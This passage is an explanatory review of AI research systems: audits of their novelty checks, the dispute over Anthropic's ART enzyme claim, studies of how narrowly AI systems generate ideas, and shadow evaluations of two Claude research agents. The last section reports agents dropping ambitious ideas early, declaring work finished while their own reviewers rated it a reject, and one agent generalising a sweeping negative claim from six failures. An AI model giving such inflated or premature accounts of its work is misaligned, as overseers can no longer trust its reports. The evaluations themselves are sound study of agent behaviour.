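In a typical novelty check, a language model turns the idea into search queries, a database returns the titles and abstracts of matching papers, and a language model judges from these whether the idea is new. In the jury example, a query about juries might not find the paper on self-consistency. Even if it did, the model would have to recognise from the abstract alone that the paper describes the same method.

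Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 17 research systems in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* and found that their novelty checks differed widely. The 2024 version of The AI Scientist retrieves up to ten papers per query and treats an idea as not novel if the model has not reached a decision after ten rounds. CoI-Agent, another idea-generating system, makes at most three queries for five papers each and treats an idea as novel if the search returns nothing. It rejects an idea only if it is nearly identical to an earlier paper, whereas the Stanford program rejects an idea if any retrieved paper has the same problem and approach.

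Other systems check novelty less thoroughly. The 2025 version of The AI Scientist searches the literature while it refines its ideas, but it doesn't give a verdict on their novelty, and a person picks the idea to run. ResearchAgent has a model rate originality from 1 to 5 without a new literature search. AutoResearchClaw measures how many words an idea shares with earlier papers, but the result is only advisory. AI-Researcher has a model pick the most novel of five ideas without computing their similarity to anything. Agent Laboratory does not check novelty before running experiments.

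### The October 2026 audit

Liu and colleagues tested six of these checks, a standalone tool for evaluating ideas called ScholarEval, and their own new check, ClaimNov. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 wherever a check needed a model to give the verdict, so the results show how each procedure performs with a 2026 model. The original systems may have done better or worse.

A check can fail by passing a copy or by rejecting something new. To test for the first error, the team took 100 papers from ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, that had appeared too late to be in Sonnet's training data. Sonnet disguised each paper as a new proposal in four ways. The lightest disguise only changed "we did" to "we propose". The heaviest started from a different problem, renamed the method and dropped the specific numbers, so that a hurried reader would take it for an unrelated idea. Of the 400 disguised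 proposals, 380 were usable. Each check received a proposal and a list of up to 20 papers that included the original, so the correct answer was to reject the proposal. The team then removed the original from the list and repeated the test, so the correct answer was to accept it.

To test for the second error, the team needed ideas that really were new. Sonnet generated 3,000 ideas from the abstracts of 30 NeurIPS papers. Claude Opus 4.6 then looked for ideas with at least one contribution that researchers published after March 2026 and none published before then. It found 407, and the team used 400. If Opus was right, a check that rejects one of these ideas is rejecting something that researchers later found worth publishing.

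| Check | Disguised papers rejected (of 380) | Rejected with the original removed (of 380) | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, 2024 | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| The AI Scientist, 2025* | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
| Stanford program | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 85 | 0 | 0.0% |
| ResearchAgent* | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| ScholarEval* | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
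| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

An asterisk marks a check that has no built-in pass mark, so the team had to choose one. A different pass mark would change those rows, and ScholarEval's zeros in particular are little evidence about the tool.

The Stanford program's perfect score on disguised papers means little, because it also rejected nearly everything else. It compares an idea with several papers one at a time and rejects it after a single match, so each extra paper adds another chance of a false alarm. AutoResearchClaw instead misses too many disguised papers. It caught 90 of the 100 most lightly disguised papers but none of the more heavily disguised ones, which shows that a little rewording can defeat a comparison of words.

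ClaimNov splits a proposal into its separate contributions, usually two or three, and searches for earlier papers that make the same claims. A model rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one, from 1 to 5, and a stronger model uses these ratings to judge whether any one paper has already done substantially all of what is proposed. Replacing the ratings with the eight most similar abstracts raised the share of later-published ideas that ClaimNov rejected from 1.5% to 11.8%. CoI-Agent did about as well as ClaimNov overall, and the difference could be due to chance.

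These figures probably overstate how well all the checks perform. The original was always on a list of no more than 20 papers, so the audit mainly tested whether a check could recognise a source rather than find one among millions.

In a smaller but more worrying test in the paper's appendix, people read 45 of the 400 supposedly new ideas alongside the 20 most similar earlier papers and judged that 17 of the ideas had already been done. After adjusting for how the 45 were chosen, Liu and colleagues estimate that only about 60% of the 400 were new. Some of the apparent false alarms in the table were therefore correct. Of the 28 ideas the readers confirmed as new, the 2024 AI Scientist check rejected 11, or 39%.

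But CoI-Agent rejected only two of the 17 ideas that people judged already done, and ClaimNov rejected none. The two best checks in the main test can detect a rewrite of a single paper, yet they missed nearly all the repetition in ideas that a model had generated in the ordinary way, which is the case that matters in practice. The evidence is thin, since only one person judged each idea, and only from abstracts, but it is a reason not to expect a 97% success rate outside the audit.

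In the same test, Opus had compared each of these ideas with the eight closest earlier papers and found that none of the contributions had already been published, but people still thought that about 40% of the ideas repeated existing work. That share is higher than Gupta and Pruthi's 24%, though the two figures are hard to compare. Sonnet generated 100 ideas from each abstract, which probably kept many of them close to well-studied problems.

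### After a wrong verdict

The effect of wrongly judging an idea unoriginal depends on the system. The 2024 version of The AI Scientist discards the idea before running any experiments. CoI-Agent tells the model which paper the idea resembled and has it write another idea, with no limit on attempts, so the mistake steers the model away from a subject that may have been good.

If the novelty check passes an unoriginal idea, the finished paper will not credit the source unless The AI Scientist finds it in its later search for citations. In the 2025 version, a person chooses among the ideas and might notice the problem first.

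Suppose a system produces 100 ideas, of which 25 are unoriginal, close to the share that Gupta and Pruthi found. At the error rates in the table, the 2024 AI Scientist check would remove all 25, along with 39 of the 75 original ideas. That loss may be tolerable for a program that can generate thousands of ideas. CoI-Agent's check would remove 24 of the 25 and only three original ideas. But if it caught unoriginal ideas only as often as in the hand-checked sample, it would remove about three of the 25. Of the 94 remaining ideas, 22 would be unoriginal, or about 23%, compared with 25% before the check.

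### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme system

A literature check can find earlier work only if it has been published, and in the autumn of 2026 a dispute arose over unpublished work. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), dated 23 September, announced that Claude had made a biological discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 Claude agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They found a gene for a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, in viruses that infect bacteria. The gene sits next to a partner gene and a long row of repeated DNA units. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing, but nobody yet knows what ART does.

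According to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the agents had flagged a pattern around a known enzyme, and Anthropic claimed that nobody had catalogued the pattern. One biologist objected that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his team had made the discovery first. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes him telling The New York Times, "we were aware of these repeats more than one year ago." The team had studied the enzymes for four years without publishing. It had also shared unpublished information with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts, and Mestre worried that Anthropic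 had trained later models on it.

Anthropic replied that it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system". It added that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that the company's molecular biology team had no access to them. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Mestre later told CNN the two results were "essentially the same finding". He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work. He thought it more plausible that the search had involved more human direction and prior knowledge than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

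Both sides could be right, because they are mostly answering different questions. Anthropic's first point is about whether ART was in the literature, and Mestre's is about who knew of it first. Nobody has yet pointed to an earlier publication that describes the enzyme, the partner gene and the repeats together, so on present evidence ART is original. If dated drafts or analyses support Mestre's claim, his team found the repeats before Claude did, but ART would still have been new to the literature when Anthropic announced it. No novelty check could have caught the overlap, because there was no paper to retrieve.

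It is harder to establish whether ART was new to the system. Anthropic's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), cites session transcripts in which Claude examined the DNA directly and recognised the unusual repeats. The transcripts are good evidence that Claude did not simply recite a known result, but they cannot rule out that something in the training data made these enzymes look promising, and outsiders can rely only on Anthropic's account of what that data contained. The role of human direction is clearer. According to Bot Mutiny, the technical report describes a search without human intervention, followed by a second phase in which the human authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code.

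### The missing human comparison

Human researchers also recombine earlier work and sometimes repeat it unknowingly. The main objection to the findings on AI ideas is therefore that an overlap rate of 24% means little until someone measures the human rate in the same way.

The audit offers some support for this reply. Liu and colleagues collected 160 human-written papers submitted to ICLR. According to a language model that read the reviews, a reviewer of each paper had said that earlier work already contained one of its contributions. ICLR still accepted 62 of the papers. When the team rewrote the papers as proposals, the 2024 AI Scientist check rejected 53% of those 62, and the Stanford program's check rejected 81%. These checks would therefore reject a good deal of acceptable human research as not novel enough to attempt. The sample can't show how often human papers in general overlap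 with earlier work, because the team chose papers whose novelty was disputed. Annotators also examined 100 of the cases that the model had identified and found a genuine challenge to the paper's novelty in only 59.

Si and colleagues' 2024 study and Zhong and colleagues' 2026 comparison both include a human baseline, but their reviewers scored the documents without searching for sources. Gupta and Pruthi's experts did search, but their 24% figure covers only AI-written documents. None of these studies appears to have had experts search for the sources of both human and AI proposals without knowing which were which.

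Most research builds on earlier papers and cites them, so borrowing one component is not a fault in itself. Proposing a method that matches an earlier one part by part, without citing it, would be a serious fault in human work too, even if a human baseline showed that it was common. A fair test should count these two kinds of overlap separately.

A comparison of AI and human documents would also have to be larger than Gupta and Pruthi's search. If the human rate were 12%, half the AI rate, a comparison of 50 documents of each kind would miss the difference about two times in three. An 80% chance of detecting it would require roughly 160 of each.

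## How wide a range of ideas AI systems explore

A program can propose many new ideas that are all similar to one another. The program in the 2024 Stanford study, for instance, mostly repeated its own earlier ideas. Reviewers and novelty checks miss this repetition when they compare each idea only with published work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that a thousand ideas could each score as novel and yet follow a handful of templates, which only a measure of the whole set would reveal. If many researchers use the same few models, their separate projects may converge too. Systems can also settle on one approach too early within a single project, but the studies below compare ideas across projects.

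### Measuring the range of a set of ideas

Most of these studies use text embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list gives a direction in space. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Distance is 1 minus similarity, and the breadth of a set of ideas is the average distance over all pairs.

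Suppose that embeddings had only four numbers (real ones can have thousands) and that one published paper sat at (1, 0, 0, 0). Two systems each propose three ideas:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| First idea | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Second idea | (0, 0.96, 0.28, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Third idea | (0, 0.96, 0, 0.28) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| Distance of each idea from the paper | 1 | 1 |
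| Average distance between ideas | 0.05 | 1 |
| Duplicates (similarity above 0.8) | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Each list, as a vector, has length 1, so the similarity of two ideas is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. For system A's first two ideas, that is 1 × 0.96 = 0.96, which gives a distance of 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. System A has in effect proposed one idea three times, but a novelty check would give all six ideas the same score because they are equally far from the paper.

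The share of duplicates is easier to understand than average distance but less informative. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026), removing duplicates during a search raised the number of unique hypotheses, but the wider range of meanings came mainly from changing how the program chose its experiments. But embeddings can also mislead. Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* that two ideas in different words can be far apart and still share one scientific approach.

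Another method sorts ideas into categories and uses normalised entropy to measure how evenly the ideas are spread. The score is 1 if every category has the same number of ideas and 0 if all the ideas are in one category. With seven categories, a set with half its ideas in one category and the rest spread evenly over the other six scores about 0.82.

Papers that cite many of the same references probably study related problems, so a program can group papers by their reference lists and treat each group as a research area within which to measure the range of ideas.

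### A survey of 6,749 scientists

In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (also titled *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*), Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to judge AI hypotheses based on their own papers. A language model extracted each paper's background, central puzzle and hypotheses, and the team discarded background that revealed those hypotheses. Then 26 models proposed hypotheses from the background and puzzle alone. Nineteen were ordinary chat models, five were reasoning models (which work through a problem in writing before they answer), and two were agents that search the web.

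In all, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings. In each set, a scientist rated one hypothesis's novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and their own willingness to adopt it. There was roughly one respondent for every 18 preprints, but respondents resembled non-respondents in career length, publications, citations and past use of AI.

Bao and colleagues measured range from the text of the hypotheses, not from the ratings. For the same paper, hypotheses from different non-reasoning models were more alike than those within or between any other groups. Hypotheses from reasoning models differed more from one another and covered a wider region on maps that compress embeddings to two or three dimensions. This compression can distort distances, but a second mapping method gave the same result. Bao and colleagues could not firmly conclude whether reasoning models range as widely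 as human authors. They tested early reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3.

The models also almost never proposed null hypotheses, which state that something has no effect or that two things are unrelated. Every model did so less often than the human authors, who seldom did so themselves. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that no model spontaneously proposes one, which its results don't support. Bao and colleagues suggest that the models learned this from the literature, since researchers tend to leave null results unpublished. This matters because a system that rarely proposes null hypotheses will rarely design studies to test them.

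Bao and colleagues also tested automated judges, which many AI scientist systems use to choose among ideas. They gave three models the same instructions as the scientists. No correlation between a model's ratings and the scientists' exceeded 0.35, so no model accounted for more than about 12% of the variation in any rating. The models gave nearly everything a score slightly above the middle of the scale. A model they trained on the scientists' ratings did better. Given two biology hypotheses, it picked the one the scientist had found more novel 69% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

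However, the scientists were more willing to adopt hypotheses that resembled their own, even though they rated these as less novel. The likelihood that a hypothesis was true influenced them more than its novelty. A system that selected ideas by predicting which ones scientists would adopt could therefore narrow its range further.

### Ideas within a research area

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, compared AI-generated ideas with human papers in 155 research areas across 12 fields, from pancreatic cancer to supply chains. They defined the areas by shared references and drew 11,520 sets of five related papers from those areas. Each run of an agent started from one set and produced one idea.

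The researchers combined five base models (GPT-5.4 and four open-weight models of 8 to 35 billion parameters) with five ways of generating ideas. The simplest method was a single direct prompt. The other four were the idea-generation parts of The AI Scientist, ResearchAgent and Agent Laboratory, and a reconstruction of Google's Co-Scientist, in which hypotheses compete in a tournament. These four could search for more papers, but only among those available when the starting papers came out. All five methods included an instruction to be novel. The runs produced 219,655 usable ideas.

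| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Average distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The first row compares the AI ideas with the starting papers. The AI ideas were 7.5% less spread out, and the direction was the same in every field except mathematics. The difference is modest, and part of it may come from the design, because an idea based on five papers will tend to fall between them, and so nearer the middle of the area.

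In the other two rows, the human papers are later papers that cited at least one of the starting papers. The AI ideas stayed about 21% closer to their starting point than these papers did. But researchers often cite a paper in passing while writing about something else, so some of the human papers' distance probably comes from such citations rather than from bold exploration.

A language model also compared the question and method of each AI idea with those in the starting papers. Only 10.5% of the ideas involved a new question, while 90.4% involved a new method. Human researchers also often apply new methods to known questions, so it is hard to tell how unusual this is without the same figures for human papers.

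### The kinds of idea that models prefer

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) looked at types of idea instead of distances. The researchers took 11,683 papers from three machine-learning conferences and *Nature Communications*, and identified four to eight earlier works that had probably led to each one. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each proposed an idea based on the titles and abstracts of those earlier works. GPT-5.4-mini then classified every human and AI idea by motivation and by method, with seven categories for each. Its labels agreed closely with the researchers' own on a test set.

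| | Human ideas | AI ideas, range over nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation: connect separate lines of work | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Method: combine or unify existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Normalised entropy of motivations | 0.926 | 0.550–0.758 |
| Normalised entropy of methods | 0.920 | 0.723–0.879 |

These differences are much larger than those in Tang and Yang's study. Gemini 3.1 Pro's motivations came closest to the human ones, but more than a third of its ideas would still need a different label for the two distributions to match. When Chen and colleagues summarized each idea from two of the models in one sentence, the main verb was a form of "integrate" in 34.2% of them, compared with 2.35% of human ideas. The human authors more often replaced one component of an existing method or separated two things that earlier work had treated together.

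The task encouraged combination, because the researchers gave the models a set of papers and told them to look for gaps across it. The human authors never worked from such a set; the researchers reconstructed it afterwards. Rewording the prompt did not remove the models' preference for combination, and replacing the abstracts with summaries of the full papers slightly strengthened it, but all these variants began with a set of papers. The human ideas had also passed peer review, and reviewers may reject many simple combinations.

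Turning on reasoning narrowed the range of ideas from both models that Chen and colleagues tested. The share of ideas motivated by connecting separate work rose from 49.7% to 71.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 52.2% to 59.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This seems to contradict the survey by Bao and colleagues, where reasoning models produced a wider range of ideas. Chen and colleagues isolated the effect of reasoning better, because they switched it on and off in the same model, while Bao and colleagues compared different models. The two studies also measured different things. A model could write about more varied subjects, which would increase embedding distances, while using the same template for each idea.

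### Attempts to widen the search

Asking AI systems for more unusual ideas may shift all their ideas in the same direction without widening the range. *IDEAFix* (2026), which used general creative tasks, found that some prompts made individual ideas rarer and more novel, but the models' solutions still resembled one another and heavily favoured digital technology.

In *Blind Variation, Selective Retention*, Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave the model that proposes ideas only a partial description of the task. They reasoned that a detailed description draws every attempt towards the same familiar methods. A later step uses the full description to turn the idea into code. The name comes from a 1960 theory by the psychologist Donald Campbell, in which creative people first produce ideas without knowing which will work and then keep the promising ones.

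Xu and colleagues tested five models, including Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 12 verifiable tasks in biology, spaceflight, machine learning and neuroscience. Each model made 112 proposals per task. A language model grouped proposals that expressed the same idea, and a proposal scored higher when fewer others shared its group. They call this score originality, but it measures how rare an idea is within the system's own output, not whether it is new to the literature. They measured usefulness as improvement over a baseline solution, on a scale where the best result in any of the experiments scores 1.

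| Prompt | Rarity | Non-obviousness | Usefulness of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt, partial description | 0.955 | 0.713 | 0.571 |
| New prompt, full description | 0.926 | 0.609 | 0.524 |
| Three existing prompts | 0.598–0.914 | 0.104–0.492 | 0.508–0.531 |

Withholding information made the ideas rarer and less obvious without making the best ones less useful. The apparent gain in usefulness, 0.047, is only slightly larger than the standard error of each figure (about 0.04), so it could be due to chance. The main results give usefulness only for the top 1% of ideas, so the average idea may have become less useful. That would matter much more where each test takes months in a laboratory than where testing is quick.

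The prompt had a larger effect on rarity than the missing information did. With the weakest existing prompt, a typical idea turned up about seven times in 112 attempts. With the new prompt, it turned up about 1.4 times when the model had the full description and 1.2 times when it did not. Actual repetition is probably higher, because human experts judged that 27% of the pairs the grouping model had counted as different were the same idea.

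The second part of the method is a model that predicts which proposals are worth testing. Discarding the half of a new batch that the model ranked lower kept 82% of the most useful 5% of proposals, while discarding half at random would keep about half of them on average. The model was trained on 40,733 earlier proposals with known results on the same 12 tasks, about 3,400 per task, and few research problems have that many earlier results to train on.

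Xu and colleagues then added both parts to SimpleTES, an existing program that repeatedly proposes and tests solutions. The final score improved on all five tasks they tried. For example, it rose from 0.629 to 0.679 in detecting anomalies in data, and from 0.906 to 0.918 in ranking genes by how strongly their activity varies across a tissue. The gene-ranking program adapted a technique that chemists use to find the lowest-energy path of a reaction.

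Training can also widen the range. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained to produce creative research proposals. Its coverage of seven research paradigms rose from 0.738 to 0.943, equivalent to about 1.4 more paradigms in regular use, and its originality scores also rose. Other attempts have met a trade-off between quality and novelty. According to Wang and colleagues, the 2026 study Heuresis found that different search strategies changed the quality, diversity and novelty of ideas, but none achieved a better combination of quality and novelty than was already possible.

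### Theories from models and from people

A set of bad ideas can be very diverse, so a wider range is not valuable in itself. Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, tested whether diversity improved results. They asked 13 senior researchers, 60 doctoral students and 25 language models to predict which features of an academic paper, such as the share of women among its authors, are associated with discussion of racial or gender inequality. Each participant also wrote a theory to explain the predictions. The team compared the predictions with patterns from a statistical analysis of a large sample of papers.

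Raters who did not know the source preferred the AI theories, which were more than twice as long as the human ones and had more causal steps. Longer and more complex theories generally got higher ratings, but their predictions were no more accurate.

The human theories were far more varied than the AI theories. The average distance between two human theories was about 2.2 times that between two AI theories. A clustering program placed at least 92% of the AI theories in dense groups in every condition, but never more than 31.5% of the human theories. The AI texts were longer, which may have made them look more alike to an embedding model. But the humans' predictions, which do not depend on length, were also more diverse, by 86% on average.

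Diversity paid off when Li and colleagues combined the predictions of each group. Accuracy here runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing:

| Prediction task | Average human | Average model | Humans combined | Models combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single features | 0.411 | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.475 |
| Gender, single features | 0.578 | 0.624 | 0.731 | 0.693 |
| Race, pairs of features | 0.128 | 0.400 | 0.348 | 0.528 |
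| Gender, pairs of features | −0.005 | −0.013 | −0.009 | −0.017 |

On the first task, the average human and the average model were equally accurate, but the combined human prediction was clearly better. People made different mistakes, which partly cancelled out, while the models tended to make the same ones. The human lead on single features remained when the groups were the same size. On pairs of features about race, people's individual predictions were weaker than the models', and the diversity of their predictions did not make up for this. The models stayed ahead when predictions were combined, although chance could explain that lead. Of the four differences between combined predictions, only the one on the first task was statistically significant, and all four tasks come from one topic in social science.

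The study compared many people with many models, and the human ideas in the other comparisons also came from many authors. A single researcher asked for a thousand ideas would probably repeat themselves too. In practice, running a model again adds less variety than asking another person. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) reports the same pattern for new product ideas.

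### Base model, prompt or selection

Much of the narrowness seems to come from the base model. In Tang and Yang's study, ideas from a single direct prompt, with no search or selection, had an average breadth of 0.546. The four more elaborate methods ranged from 0.541 to 0.570, so the scaffold made little difference. Ideas from different models in the same area were 0.570 apart on average, compared with 0.599 for human papers, so mixing models did not match human breadth either. GPT-5.4 had the lowest breadth of the five models, at 0.518, so a stronger model will not necessarily explore more widely.

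Training may narrow the range of ideas that AI systems explore. After a model has learned from general text, developers train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied this further training in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released versions from every stage. The version built for reasoning lost 62% of the original diversity of its answers when it learned to imitate worked answers from two other models. The version built for direct answers, which learned from examples from more sources, lost 38% at the same stage and another 23% of the original diversity when it learned to prefer some answers over others. Both ended with little more than a third of the original diversity. Models that skipped these two stages and learned only by trial and error kept 93%.

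Karouzos and colleagues found that switching off the model's written reasoning did not restore the lost diversity, so they conclude that the loss comes from what the model has learned. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model on general tasks such as summaries, stories and mathematics. Some of the loss was beneficial because it removed wrong answers. Their result is a plausible explanation for the narrow range of research ideas, but they did not test that explanation directly.

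The prompt also affects the range of ideas, especially through the papers it contains. Wang and colleagues generated 45,000 ideas on 15 machine-learning topics, varying only the papers in the prompt. In their main comparison of four models from 2025, ideas based on the same eight papers were 5.6% to 17.9% less diverse than ideas generated without any papers. When the team pooled ideas based on ten different sets of papers, four of the five ways of choosing papers made the pool 10.2% to 18.1% more diverse than with no papers. The fifth, which followed chains of citations, picked similar papers each time and made almost no difference. Average quality and novelty changed little.

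A system that keeps returning to the same papers will therefore tend to produce similar ideas. Changing the papers between runs is an easy way to partly fix this, but it may help less with newer models. In the 2026 versions of the same four model families, ideas generated without papers were more diverse than in earlier versions, and supplying papers no longer widened the range on average.

There is less evidence on how selection affects the range of ideas. Co-Scientist's ideas, which went through a tournament, were no narrower than those from the direct prompt (0.563 against 0.546), though the two methods differ in other ways. The scientists' preference for familiar hypotheses suggests that selection could narrow the range, while *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* found that a better way of choosing experiments widened it. None of these studies reports the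 breadth of a single pool of ideas before and after selection. That test would need only the ideas a system generated and a list of those it kept.

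## Giving up ambitious approaches early and failing to start over

Kirgis and colleagues examined how agents decide which ideas to pursue, when to drop one and when to start again. In their shadow evaluations, two agents worked on the questions of two unpublished papers. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours. They then spent most of the remaining days on weaker ones, although the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance.

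### Two questions from unpublished papers

Researchers had submitted both papers to NeurIPS 2026. The Personas paper, partly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, is about traits, which are stable patterns of behaviour in language models, such as being formal or cautious. Further training can strengthen a trait by changing the model's weights, the numbers it has learned. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives a direction in which the weights can be moved to make the model show more or less of the trait. The agent had to find out whether such directions form a structured space in which traits can be measured, combined and controlled. It also had to test whether the directions affect some behaviour that the agent had not trained.

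The TabPFN paper, from a team that includes University of Toronto researchers, is about models that make predictions from tables of data. Such a model reads a set of labelled rows and predicts the labels of new rows without retraining. If the new rows come from a different population, the model's accuracy can fall without anyone noticing. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy has dropped, but not in response to harmless changes such as a rescaled column. The alarm could use the model's internals but not the correct labels for the new rows, and it had to exploit something specific to this kind of model.

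Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. Each had $3,000 of credit for model calls and a separate allowance for renting GPUs, the processors used to train models. The team later extended the 120-hour deadline by 24 hours, to six days. The papers' authors helped set these budgets, which were meant to be enough for one question from each paper. The agents could check their time and spending at any point and could start subagents, separate copies of the model with their own instructions.

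In pilot runs, agents settled on an approach too quickly, so the team barred them from writing the paper during the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough.

One author of each original paper wrote the review, using the NeurIPS form:

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
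| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

### The TabPFN run

The agent first looked inside the model for signals that might change when accuracy falls, such as how much attention the model gives each labelled row. It considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It did not try a seventh, although more than 100 hours remained before the original deadline.

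The agent instead changed the goal. It argued that no such detector could exist and set out to write a paper about this negative result. The subagent enforcing the 48-hour rule twice refused to end the exploration stage, then agreed. The agent committed to its main finding about 40 hours earlier than it had planned.

The agent spent most of the following days supporting that finding. Four rented GPU machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, and it diagnosed and fixed the problem. It sent a first draft to several AI reviewers and went through ten rounds of review and revision. When a repeat of the experiments on a second model seemed to reverse the negative finding, it checked the statistics and found an error.

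The agent declared the work finished at about hour 116, although its own reviewer still rated the paper a weak reject and its report listed what it would do with more time. The team gave it another day to do those things and asked for a rewrite because the text was so hard to follow. The agent submitted the final version at about hour 142, with 59% of its model credit unspent. Its reviewer again rated the paper a weak reject.

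The paper claimed that no alarm can detect a change in which the inputs look the same but the correct labels are different. This is true almost by definition, because the alarm uses only the inputs. The paper also claimed that looking inside the model gives no advantage over methods that work with any model. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called the step from a few failed signals to this general claim "a huge leap".

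The agent also proposed an alarm that uses only the model's predictions. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1, the alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but 0.60 on real ones. Nguyen considered it either identical to one published method or part of another.

### The Personas run

The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and three methods. It tested the first, got some basic positive results and ignored the other two. It stopped exploring after five hours, and the subagent assigned to enforce the rule approved this at the first request.

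The agent had hoped to show that trained traits carry over to behaviour it had not trained. An early test found no such effect, so it dropped the claim and expanded the experiments behind the negative finding to cover models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Its first self-review gave the paper 3 out of 10. It then ran the stronger experiments the reviewer had asked for, including a comparison with a rival method that changes a model's internal signals as the model runs. With the same training budget, the rival method performed well enough to overturn the paper's main claim.

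The agent reported that it was finished while still rating the paper below a weak accept. After the team extended the deadline by a day, the agent tried a new method in a nine-hour test on three GPUs, but it clearly failed. This was the closest either agent came to starting over late in the project, and it happened only because of the extension.

Spending charts from Kirgis and colleagues show that the Personas agent spent $1,130 of its $3,000 in model credit and the TabPFN agent $1,235. The agents used $392 of $500 and $69 of $100 in GPU time, and nearly all of their allotted hours. The team's description of most of the agents' budgets as unused is therefore true only of the model credit.

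### Dropped too soon, then kept too long

In both runs, the agents showed premature abandonment (dropping an approach before the evidence justified it) and obstinacy (continuing with one after the evidence had turned against it). The order in which they worked helps explain how both can happen in one project. They first tested their most ambitious idea on small or artificial datasets. When the test failed, they moved on to a less ambitious idea, so the one left at the end was usually the weakest. David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, wrote that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

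Small tests are risky because they often miss a real effect. Suppose two of six approaches would work, and a quick test detects a working approach 30% of the time. An agent that never returns to a rejected idea would then discard both working approaches 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7).

The evidence that the agent gave up too early is stronger for the Personas run. Africa thought the carry-over effect, which is hard to produce even in good conditions, was missing largely because the training sets were small and hand-written. The early test may therefore have failed because of its data, but the agent concluded that the idea itself didn't work.

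In the TabPFN run, the agent may have been right to drop the six approaches. Nguyen wrote that, in his experience, the signals it had tried do not work. The agent's tests were too weak to show this, but a better test would probably have led to the same decision. Its more serious mistakes were concluding from six failures that nothing could work and ending its search with most of its time left.

Backtracking means discarding a failed approach and returning to an earlier choice. Both agents often did this on a small scale, by rerunning experiments and adding checks, but neither discarded its main approach and returned to exploration. They could have done so by giving the question to a new subagent that had no record of the failed attempts. They routinely used subagents for other jobs but rarely for this.

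### Answering criticism with caveats

Each agent had a review subagent that saw only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form. The two agents obtained 14 self-reviews, and none recommended acceptance. The first Personas review score was 3 out of 10, and all the others were 4. The number of weaknesses listed grew from 10 to 20 over the four Personas reviews.

When a review questioned the basis of the work, the agents usually narrowed their claims and added qualifications. These changes made the work more honest but no more interesting, and hard to read. The last Personas self-review criticized "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers". Africa also found the prose so hedged that it obscured what the agent had done.

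The AI reviews identified many of the problems that the human experts later raised. Both Africa and the subagent objected that the agent had hand-picked the five traits it studied (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical). They also doubted its main measure, which counted words associated with a trait after training the model on text full of such words. But these objections appeared in long lists alongside minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight.

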